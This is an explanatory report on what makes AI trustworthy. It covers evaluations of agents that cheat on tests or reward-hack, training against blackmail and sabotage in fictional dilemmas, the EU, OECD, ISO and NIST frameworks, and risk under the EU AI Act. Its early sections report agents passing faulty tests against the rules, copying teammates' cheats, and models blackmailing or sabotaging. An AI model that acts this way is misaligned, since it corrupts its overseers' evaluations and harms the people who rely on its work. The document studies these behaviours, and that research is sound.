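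OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent, although one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 on Kelly and colleagues' simple questions. So a family of models that is better at answering correctly will not necessarily cheat less.

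The rates are uncertain, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. They are also averages, so an agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent. An employer whose work resembled that one scenario would find that the agent cheated far more often than that. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It says it funds its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

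The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It counts a model as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8 per cent. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. It also does not infer a human-like intent to deceive, which is sensible, because the agent that deleted the other team's file may have been careless rather than badly aligned, and a count of incidents cannot show which.

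Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested more directly whether a good record carries over to new circumstances. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Agents built on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, broke this rule 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94 per cent of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

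The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A provider that had tested the model working alone could have reported in good faith that it followed the rule 93 per cent of the time, while a customer who ran it in teams might have seen it break the rule most of the time. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when they were told in one extra sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

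This is strong evidence for the argument's conclusion but weaker evidence for its premise about aims. Vaid suggests that the agents took the acceptance as permission, or that the teammate's code showed them a method that worked. Either could be true of an agent that had no hidden aim when it worked alone. Reliability also sometimes carries over. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although it cheated in some of Gray Swan's scenarios.

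Evidence about competence can also be hard to separate from evidence about alignment. Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The researchers noted that an agent may copy few cheats because it has trouble making them work. A weak agent's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger successor will behave.

### How far trained good behaviour carries over

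When a model misbehaves in a test, an obvious remedy is to train it on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material.

| Further training | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
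|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI more often explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of such dilemmas with reasons | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The copy trained to give advice did better on a broader assessment of alignment, although its training looked much less like the test. Both copies had the same excellent score on the test, so a reader who saw only the last two figures in the table could not have known that they behaved differently elsewhere.

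The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas of this kind, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Seemingly irrelevant details can matter too. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

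These experiments used older models and artificial dilemmas. Encouragingly, they also showed that some kinds of training do carry over. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching a model why some actions are better is more effective than only showing it good behaviour. The quality of the examples also mattered. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1 to 19 per cent.

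### A missing ingredient or missing evidence

None of these findings refutes the view that trustworthiness is reliability. Reliability is relative to conditions, so a model that cheats when its teammates do was never reliable in teams, however well it did alone. On this reply, the argument about aims shows that our evidence for reliability is incomplete, but not that trustworthiness requires anything more than reliability.

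The reply is that a tool is unreliable in any condition of use where its aim would make it rank applicants badly. If the aim would never make it rank anyone badly, it is hard to see what applicants have to fear from it. Højmark and colleagues' way of measuring aims supports this reply, because they measure how far a model's behaviour would change if its beliefs about the grader were different. An aim in this sense adds nothing once we know what the system would do in every relevant circumstance. Manzini and colleagues also distinguish whether an assistant is trustworthy from whether a user has good evidence that it is, and the argument about aims mostly concerns the evidence.

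The weak point is the phrase "condition of use". Suppose a hospital uses a tool that ranks nurses fairly only as long as someone audits it every week, and the hospital does these audits and has no plans to stop. The tool performs as required in every condition in which it will be used, but many people would hesitate to call it trustworthy. A defender can answer, as with Potter's sexist employer, that the conditions should include likely changes, such as a budget cut that ends the audits. This is reasonable, but someone then has to judge which possibilities are close enough to count, and that cannot be settled by test results.

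For a ranking tool, the reply seems right. Competence and alignment are then names for different ways a tool can fail to do what its users and applicants need, rather than separate ingredients of trustworthiness. The tool may be unable to identify good nurses, or it may be able to identify them but rank applicants by something else. The distinction is still useful, because a more capable model might fix the first fault and make the second worse. If the reply is wrong, a tool could do everything required of it in every condition of use and still not deserve trust, and no test of its performance would show this.

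The reply also makes reliability harder to establish. Dorsch and Deroy argued that a machine's track record can play the role that good character plays in trusting a person. But this holds only where use resembles the tests, or where the tests would have exposed a rival aim. In other cases, the evidence for reliability also includes how the developer trained the model and what outside auditors found. A hospital choosing a ranking tool should therefore ask for tests in which the best nurse is not the one with the familiar template, the one past managers would have picked or the one the recruiter is most likely to approve.

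## How official frameworks define trustworthy AI

A hospital that cannot run such tests may look instead for a tool that meets an official definition of trustworthy AI. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published one in April 2019, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, adopted its AI principles the same year. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a much shorter definition in 2022 in the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in January 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework. In all four documents, trustworthiness involves more than reliability.

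| Framework | What makes AI trustworthy | Part played by reliability |
|---|---|---|
| EU Expert Group, 2019 | Being lawful, ethical and robust, which the group spells out in seven requirements | One element of one requirement |
| OECD, 2019 | Following five principles | No principle of its own; closest to "robustness, security and safety" |
| ISO/IEC, 2022 | Meeting stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Matters as far as stakeholders expect it |
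| NIST, 2023 | Having seven characteristics, balanced according to the context of use | With validity, the base for the other six |

### The EU and OECD lists

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) summarises the seven requirements in the EU guidelines. People must be able to oversee an AI system and make their own decisions. The system must be technically robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly and without discrimination, and take account of the well-being of society and the environment. Someone must also be accountable for it. Reliability is part of technical robustness and safety, along with accuracy, security, resilience and reproducibility. A tool that ranks nurses applying for jobs could therefore be perfectly reliable and still fall short of the guidelines because, for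 example, a rejected nurse cannot challenge the result.

The OECD's principles are similar to the EU's list and concern sustainability; human rights, privacy and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The EU list has had more legal effect because the AI Act turned much of it into binding duties for high-risk systems, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe.

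### Stakeholders' expectations

The ISO/IEC definition avoids a list, but its term "expectations" is ambiguous. If nurses who trained abroad have learned to expect software to ignore their diplomas, a tool that does so meets their expectations. The definition is plausible only if it means what people are *entitled* to expect, and it then needs an account of what that is. Stakeholders can also have incompatible expectations. A hospital manager may expect a shortlist like last year's, while an older nurse expects a fair chance that last year's applicants did not get.

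The words "in a verifiable way" in the ISO/IEC definition make evidence part of trustworthiness. If a provider's tool treats every applicant fairly but the provider lets nobody test it, the tool might deserve trust in the ordinary sense, but it is not trustworthy under this definition. That is a reasonable choice for a standards body, because a buyer can't act on a property that nobody can check. However, a system can lose its trustworthiness under the standard while its behaviour stays the same.

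### Reliability and risk in the NIST framework

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is that a system is valid and reliable. The others are safety; security, including resilience; transparency and accountability; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows them as the base for the others. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST takes its definition of reliability from the ISO/IEC specification and adds that the time period in that definition may be a system's entire lifetime.

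NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI because a system can have the others and still not do its job. A program that ranks nurses at random favours no age group, is easy to explain and needs no personal data, but no hospital should trust it to find good nurses. Reliability is not enough on its own, however. The tool that copied managers' past choices did so very reliably but would still fail on fairness.

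Reliability comes in degrees, so making it a necessary condition for trustworthiness requires a threshold. NIST's framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Two hospitals could therefore follow it conscientiously and still disagree about whether the same tool is reliable enough.

NIST links trustworthiness to risk, which its slides *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* define as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Neglecting the seven characteristics of trustworthiness can increase both. If a hospital's tool often misreads foreign diplomas, a good nurse is more likely to lose her place. If the hospital offers no way to appeal, the mistake also does her more harm, because nobody will correct it.

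NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) also says that understanding and managing risks helps to make systems more trustworthy, which in turn cultivates public trust. The framework divides this work into four functions. A hospital would *govern* by deciding who is responsible for the ranking tool, *map* by working out whom it affects and how, *measure* by estimating how likely and how serious its mistakes are, and *manage* by choosing safeguards and monitoring the results. NIST describes how risk and trustworthiness affect each other, but it does not define a trustworthy system as one with little risk.

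The framework is voluntary, and its text is changing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 is being revised, and in April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a companion document on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. NIST's graphic for the new version still shows the same four functions.

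### Trustworthiness as keeping contracts

A developer who reads that a system should be accurate and fair still does not know how accurate or how fair. Jacovi and colleagues address this by defining trustworthiness through "contracts", which are explicit commitments fixed in advance. Ferrario (2025) explains in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that, under this approach, a system is trustworthy if it can keep its contracts, which its designers usually write. One contract might require accuracy above 90 per cent, and another a false positive rate of at most 7.5 per cent in every demographic group. A third might require the system to be available 99.9 per cent of the time over any 30 days, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime.

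The idea comes partly from Hawley's commitment account of trust, with two changes. A contract has to be explicit, while Hawley's commitments can be implicit. Also, the designers make the commitment here but the software has to meet it, whereas in Hawley's examples the person who has the commitment must also keep it.

In this definition, a single contract, such as the one on downtime, can be about reliability. Keeping *all* the contracts over time is also a kind of reliability, where the contracts are the requirements. The approach is therefore much closer to the reliability view than its list of ethical properties suggests.

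Ferrario calls the full set of contracts a system's "trustworthiness profile" and adds a function, τ(t), for how well the system is meeting them at time t. In a toy example with only the accuracy contract,

- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent,
- τ(t) = 0.5 if it is at least 70 but below 90 per cent,
- τ(t) = 0 otherwise.

If accuracy drops below 90 per cent as applicants and their CVs change, τ falls to 0.5. The provider can then retrain the tool to bring τ back to 1.

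Ferrario aims to define when two AI systems count as the same system: they must perform the same function and have the same profile and the same level of trustworthiness. In a later example, a vendor offers airports two equally accurate face-recognition systems and asks much more for the faster one. Whether they are the same system depends on whether speed is in the contracts, which gives the buyer and the vendor something definite to argue about. But the answer also depends on how coarse the levels are. With the toy function, a ranking tool that misranks 72 of 800 applicants and one that misranks 8 both score 1.

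A more serious difficulty is that a tool can keep sensible-looking contracts and still treat people badly. Suppose a hospital's tool produces these results:

| Applicants | Qualified | Qualified and shortlisted | Unqualified | Unqualified but shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under fifty | 60 | 54 | 540 | 27 |
| Over fifty | 40 | 10 | 160 | 8 |

The tool is right about 729 of the 800 applicants, or 91 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants it shortlists, is 5 per cent for both younger and older nurses. It meets both the accuracy and fairness contracts, yet it rejects 10 per cent of the qualified younger nurses and 75 per cent of the qualified older ones.

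A further contract that limits how many qualified applicants the tool may reject in each group would fix this problem, and the ability to add such precise, testable requirements is the main strength of the approach. But the tool was unfair to the older nurses before anyone wrote the new contract, even though it kept the existing ones, so trustworthiness must involve more than keeping existing contracts.

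### Whether a list can define trustworthiness

The official lists include parts of trustworthiness, evidence of it and causes of it. One can tell these apart by changing one item while holding the rest of a tool's behaviour fixed. If a ranking tool starts to misrank older nurses, it deserves less trust for that reason alone, so fairness is part of trustworthiness. If the provider loses its records of the training data, the rankings stay the same but an auditor has less information for judging the tool, so the records were evidence of trustworthiness. Careful selection of training data tends to cause good rankings, but a tool that ranked just as well without it would be no worse for applicants.

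Transparency matters largely because it helps people judge a system's other qualities. NIST observes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is accurate or fair. Transparency may also matter for its own sake, since a hospital that uses AI to rank job applicants arguably owes a rejected nurse an explanation even when the ranking was right.

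These differences matter to anyone who adds up scores. If a provider publishes a candid report showing that its tool misranks older nurses, it has done very well on transparency, but the report is also a strong reason not to buy the tool. A checklist that adds a point for the report and subtracts one for the bias would give the tool the same score as an unbiased tool with no report.

A list also leaves out the reason each item is on it. The EU and OECD lists include sustainability or environmental well-being, and NIST's seven characteristics do not. A ranking tool's heavy electricity use may be a good reason not to run it, but it is hard to see why a nurse should trust its ranking any less. A defender of the longer lists could answer that the public also depends on AI companies and trusts them not to do needless damage. That answer is fair, but it relies on an idea of who is trusting whom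 with what, and this idea serves as a definition of trustworthiness.

The revision of NIST's framework also suggests that an official list does not make a system trustworthy. When a government has an item added to or removed from such a list, every ranking tool in use deserves as much trust as it did before. The list is only a guide to trustworthiness, and it can be a good or bad one.

The lists are still useful, just as vehicle inspections help drivers without defining a safe car. But developers need to know what to measure, and *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) argues that they often do not, because terms such as "transparency" lack unambiguous definitions. The paper proposes a shared vocabulary that would connect what each component does, such as ranking items, to the requirements on the EU list. It also warns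 against using this vocabulary as a stamp of approval.

### When two items conflict

One component can improve one aspect of trustworthiness and harm another. Di Scala and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that supports technical robustness by being consistent, but may worsen bias by relying too much on popular items. A ranking tool that consistently favours applicants who resemble past employees has the same problem.

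NIST also notes that accuracy can conflict with interpretability, and even with robustness, although accuracy and robustness both support the base of its framework. Privacy measures can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which can affect fairness. They can also make unfairness harder to detect. Suppose a provider protects privacy by merging every group of fewer than twenty people into "other". If its test set contains fifteen nurses with foreign diplomas, nobody can calculate how often the tool fails those nurses.

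The frameworks differ on how to judge an AI system's overall trustworthiness when it does better on some characteristics than on others. NIST says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Ferrario instead combines the requirements into one overall signal, which can stay the same despite a minor drop in accuracy. These approaches can disagree about whether an update makes a system more trustworthy. Suppose an update raises a tool's accuracy score from 0.80 to 0.95 and lowers its fairness score from 0.70 to 0.65. The tool has become more trustworthy if judged by its average score, which rises from 0.75 to 0.80, but less trustworthy if judged by its lowest score, which falls from 0.70 to 0.65.

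The weakest-link rule, which scores a system by its lowest-scoring characteristic, protects applicants better here, but it cannot apply to every characteristic on a list. It would give a spam filter that doesn't explain its decisions a score close to zero, though few people need those explanations. NIST accepts that not every characteristic matters in every setting, so someone has to decide which ones count before applying the rule. The rule also assumes that the scores of 0.65 for fairness and 0.95 for accuracy are on a common scale, which nobody has established.

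A hospital can measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a hiring tool that it can explain to applicants, but NIST acknowledges that measurement cannot settle whether such a tradeoff is worthwhile. NIST asks organisations to resolve these conflicts openly and give reasons they can defend. It also recommends that a broad set of interested parties inform the decision to use a system. In hiring, the employer usually makes that decision before most applicants know that the tool exists.

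## How the EU AI Act defines risk

The EU AI Act gives legal force to a definition of risk much like NIST's. Under the Act's definition, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, risk combines how likely harm is to occur with how severe it would be. The definition leaves open what counts as harm and how to measure and combine probability and severity.

### A definition from product safety

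The wording of the Act's definition comes from product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of technical standards on safety, has almost the same definition. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points to a similar one in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which governs how national authorities check products on sale. The EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety, quoted on ERA's *Risk* page, refers to the probability of "a hazard causing harm".

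A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the blade of a circular saw. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page previews a draft standard that applies this way of thinking to AI, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026. Under the draft, the probability of harm depends partly on how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Suppose 5 per cent of a hospital's applicants have foreign diplomas, the ranking tool misreads 20 per cent of those diplomas, and a recruiter who rereads these applications misses one mistake in ten. The probability that an application suffers an uncorrected misreading is

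0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. If the recruiter stops rereading, it rises to 1 in 100, although the tool is exactly as reliable as before.

ISO 31000, the best-known general standard for risk management, defines risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are usually those of the organisation managing the risk. If a hospital wants to fill forty posts by September, a tool that turns away older nurses but fills every post on time poses little risk to that objective, apart from the chance of a lawsuit. Under the AI Act, harm to the nurses counts even if it does not affect the hospital. A hospital could make fair treatment one of its objectives and reach a similar result under ISO 31000, but that would be its choice. The draft AI standard explicitly does not cover managing risks to organisations themselves.

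### What counts as harm

Article 3 does not define harm, but the Act refers repeatedly to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues use these references to interpret the Act's definition of risk. Health includes mental health, and fundamental rights include those in the EU's Charter, such as the rights to human dignity, data protection, non-discrimination and a fair trial. The Act also mentions risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. This is much broader than traditional product safety, which rarely has to address risks such as discrimination.

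The draft standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. It adapts the definition in Guide 51 by adding interference with rights and removing damage to property and the environment, which now counts only when it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. This is narrower than the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI-controlled heater burned down an empty barn and could not have hurt anyone, that might be a serious incident under the Act but not a harm under the draft.

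"Interference" means impairing the protection that a right provides. The person need not lose anything or even know about it. If someone reads my personal information without my consent, that interferes with my privacy whether or not I suffer any other damage. Similarly, if a ranking tool marks down a nurse because of her age, it interferes with her right to non-discrimination even if she would have come last anyway. A hospital that counted only lost jobs would miss this harm.

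However, not every interference is illegal. *AI Risk Management* distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which may legally be limited under certain conditions. If the law requires a hospital to check nurses' criminal records, the check may interfere with their privacy but still be legal. A list of harms that follows the draft could therefore include some that the law allows.

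### Systemic risk and "presenting a risk"

The Act uses "systemic risk" only for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build.

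If fifty providers built ranking tools on one advanced model that undervalues older applicants, the bias would spread widely. But much weaker models can have the same bias, so it is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities. Help with making a biological weapon would be a clearer example of systemic risk if only the most advanced models could provide it.

"Presenting a risk" has a different meaning from both "risk" and "high-risk". CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a companion draft about keeping logs, takes the term from Regulation 2019/1020. The term covers products that could do harm beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable" given their purpose and foreseeable use. For AI systems, only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights count. Every kettle carries some risk of scalding, but a kettle whose handle falls off presents a risk in this sense. Unlike the basic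 definition of risk, the term includes a judgement about what is acceptable. A chatbot outside the high-risk class may present a risk if it tells diabetics to stop taking insulin, whereas a well-made ranking tool may not, even though it is high-risk.

### Prohibited, high-risk and other systems

The Act prohibits some uses of AI, imposes requirements on high-risk systems and leaves most other systems largely unregulated. Many accounts add a "limited risk" class for systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told they are dealing with AI. Gasiola and colleagues omit this class because some legal scholars do not consider it a separate level of risk.

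The prohibited practices include using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), these two prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. The amendments left the definition of risk unchanged.

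A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. A system that stops lift doors from closing on people might be an example. Alternatively, the system may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including policing, education and employment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

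The ranking tool is therefore high-risk because of its purpose, not because of any measured harm. It would be in the same class whether it misranked one nurse in ten or one in a million. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the class. The class depends on the purpose that the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the same guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertisements show the product screening CVs.

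Probability and severity matter more when someone has to decide on the boundaries of the high-risk class. The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if its risk is at least as great as that of uses already on the list. Article 6(3) works in the other direction. It exempts a system with a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as renaming CV files;
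- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar of a recruiter's report;
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person reviews them properly;
- preparing for an assessment that falls under a listed use.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their likely performance at work. A ranking tool does this, so it remains classified as high-risk however safe it is. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) describes a recruitment-related tool that might otherwise have qualified under the third condition but is high-risk because it profiles people. A provider cannot avoid this classification by dividing a ranking tool into several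 harmless-looking programs, because the European Commission would assess them together as a single system.

*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) criticises the Act for relying on fixed categories instead of judging systems case by case. The criticism is valid for an unusually safe ranking tool, which falls into the same class as a dangerous one. But case-by-case classification would require someone to estimate each system's risk, and the provider, who would often have the most information, has a reason to make the estimate low. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported Ebers's research, though the paper states that the views are the author's own.

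### Probability of what?

Gasiola and colleagues show that a probability means little until we specify the event. Their example is a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain, which might mean that it rained on 40 per cent of similar days or that rain will fall for about 40 per cent of the day. In the second case, it is almost certain to rain at some point. For an AI system, the event could be harm in one interaction or harm at some point during the year.

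If the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 per application, and applications are independent, the probability of at least one harm in n applications is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Applications | Probability of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 800 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A provider who calls the harm very unlikely for any one applicant and a regulator who calls it almost certain over 10,000 applications could both be right about the same tool. The expected number of harms is often more useful than either probability, because it does not depend on whether the harms occur independently. If the misreadings came only in batches of forty, when an agency submitted its nurses together, the probability of any harm in 10,000 applications would fall to about 22 per cent, but the expected number would still be ten.

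Small harms can also accumulate for one person. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. Looking at one post at a time might make the risk seem negligible.

Even when everyone agrees on the event, its probability can be hard to estimate. If a provider tests its tool n times and finds no failures, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero. A Bayesian estimate combines the results with a prior, a view of which rates were plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally plausible, the estimate is 1/(n + 2). A more cautious provider might use the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

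| Clean tests | Observed rate | Bayesian estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 8.3% | 26% |
| 300 | 0% | 0.33% | 1% |

If the observed rate were the accepted measure, a provider would have little reason to run more than ten tests, because further tests could only make its product look worse. The other two measures give it a reason to run more. Gasiola and colleagues associate the estimate of zero with "frequentist" statistics, which is a little unfair, since a competent frequentist would also report the upper bound.

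For some harms there is no useful record. Ebers describes the traditional distinction between risks, which have statistical probabilities, and uncertainties, which we cannot quantify. Even a careful calculation of risk can also leave out harms that nobody has thought of. For example, the provider could hardly have estimated the probability of mistreating the nurse jailed for treating protesters, because it had never imagined such an applicant.

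### Severity and the dispute over quantifying rights

Severity is usually harder to measure than probability. If a nurse loses a job, her lost salary can be measured, but it is less clear how to measure the harm if her age counted against her without affecting the result. People may also value the same loss differently. The effects of a mistake can be hard to trace too, since a nurse who misses one post may later miss a promotion that the post would have qualified her for.

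Money is a convenient unit for comparing harms, but it suits some rights better than others. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the Act concluded that the impact on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in monetary terms. Courts do sometimes award money for violations of rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. That sum compensated one person for one incident, so it does not establish a monetary value for data protection in general.

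Ebers argues that measuring violations of rights by degree is a mistake, because fundamental rights are non-negotiable minimum protections that an action either violates or does not. Ebers quotes Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave's view that we cannot rank violations "on a sliding scale from trivial to serious" without problems. Risk analysis also tends to assess effects on society as a whole, so a favourable total may hide a severe harm to one person.

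Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already assess how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate. Courts can judge that one interference is worse than another without assigning numbers. Over many cases, these judgements may reveal a ranking of harms. *AI Risk Management* is compatible with this approach, since its definition of severity does not require a numerical measure.

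The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether a hospital unlawfully discriminated against a nurse is a yes-or-no question, but how badly it treated her is a matter of degree. A court can find that two employers both broke the law and still order one to pay more compensation. Yeung and Bygrave themselves accept that violations can differ in scale and magnitude.

The objection to adding harms up is stronger. Suppose a tool discriminates against one nurse, which we score as a harm of 5,000, and saves each of 10,000 other applicants a minor inconvenience, which we score as 1. The total favours the tool, but few people would think this justifies the discrimination. We can accept that the severity of the harm to the nurse can be measured without accepting that small benefits to others can cancel it.

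Ranking severity as low, medium or high is enough for deciding which harms to examine first, but not for calculating an average. Suppose harm A has a probability of 0.1 and medium severity, and harm B has a probability of 0.05 and high severity. If low, medium and high score 1, 2 and 3, multiplying probability by severity gives 0.2 for A and 0.15 for B. If they score 1, 10 and 100, it gives 1 for A and 5 for B. The order of severity is the same on both scales, but the greater risk changes from A to B.

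### Combining probability and severity

The simplest way to combine the two components is to multiply them. If a system could cause several harms E, each with probability P(E) and severity s(E), its expected risk is

Σ P(E) × s(E).

Suppose a tool that ranks job applicants has a 0.1 probability of misreading an applicant's job title, which lowers her ranking by a few places and has a severity of 10. It also has a 0.0001 probability of revealing her home address to a violent former partner, which has a severity of 5,000. The expected risk is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the misread title and 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.5 for the leak. An employer who prioritized by expected risk would deal with the misread job titles first.

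Under what Gasiola and colleagues call a "severity-first" approach, the employer would start with harms above some level of severity, say 1,000, and only then consider their probability, so it would deal with the leak first. This matches most people's intuitions and is also practical. Ranking by expected risk would put the job titles first only if the leak's probability were below 0.0002. To show by testing alone that the probability is that low, the provider would need about 15,000 tests without a leak, but it needs no tests to see that the leak would be much worse.

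However, a severity-first rule can neglect common harms. Over 10,000 applications, we would expect 1,000 misread titles, with a total severity of 10,000, and one leak, with a severity of 5,000. If the employer never examined harms below its severity threshold, it would ignore the misread titles, even though their total severity is larger. A sensible employer would examine the most severe harms first and then the less severe ones.

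Gasiola and colleagues also describe a "probability-first" approach and note that the order in which severity and probability are considered can change the result. The order makes no difference if the employer only sets a minimum for each component, because the same harms pass both tests either way. It does matter if the final test is whether expected risk exceeds 0.4. Only the leak passes that test if the employer first removes every harm with a severity below 1,000, while only the misread titles pass if the employer first removes every harm with a probability below 0.01.

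Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. Annex III lists uses that can have severe effects, and a low probability of harm may then help to exempt a system. They also cite the ban, with some exceptions, on police use of real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places, which does not depend on the probability of harm. However, an approach based on expected risk might also support this ban, because such a system scans everyone who walks past and is almost certain to interfere with somebody's privacy. Other prohibitions do mention likelihood, such as the one on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in a way "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm. Gasiola and colleagues treat likelihood as a secondary test, but the wording fits other approaches too.

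They also think the Act's classes reflect more than probability and severity. On their account, lawmakers weighed a system's expected risk against the benefits of its purpose, and the amount regulation would reduce that risk against the cost of regulating. For example, the medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition at work make sense only if benefits count. Ebers, by contrast, complains that the Act contains no risk-benefit analysis. These views can both be right, because lawmakers may have considered benefits when they wrote the exceptions, but a provider whose system is prohibited cannot escape the ban merely by showing that its product does more good than harm.

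### Risk hacking

Because risk can be calculated in many ways, a provider can choose the one that makes its system look safest. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". A provider could do it without making a false statement, for example by reporting the probability of harm per application instead of per year, by running few tests and treating the absence of failures as a probability of zero, or by averaging severity over all applicants when most of the harm falls on older nurses.

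A provider might want to keep its system out of the high-risk class or do less to make it safe. Article 6(3) makes the first easier because providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, although authorities supervise them. A company that sells a ranking tool has less opportunity to do this, since profiling rules out the exemption. It could still describe the tool as merely "organising" applications, or understate the remaining risks when deciding which safeguards the tool needs.

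Gasiola and colleagues infer the danger from companies' incentives and do not document actual cases. Few cases may exist so far, because the requirements for tools like this one do not apply yet. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. The provider of the ranking tool would then have to report both the 0.1 per cent chance of harm per application and the ten harms expected in every 10,000 applications. This would make selective reporting harder but also cost more, and Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge that measuring probability even once can be expensive for small and medium-sized companies.

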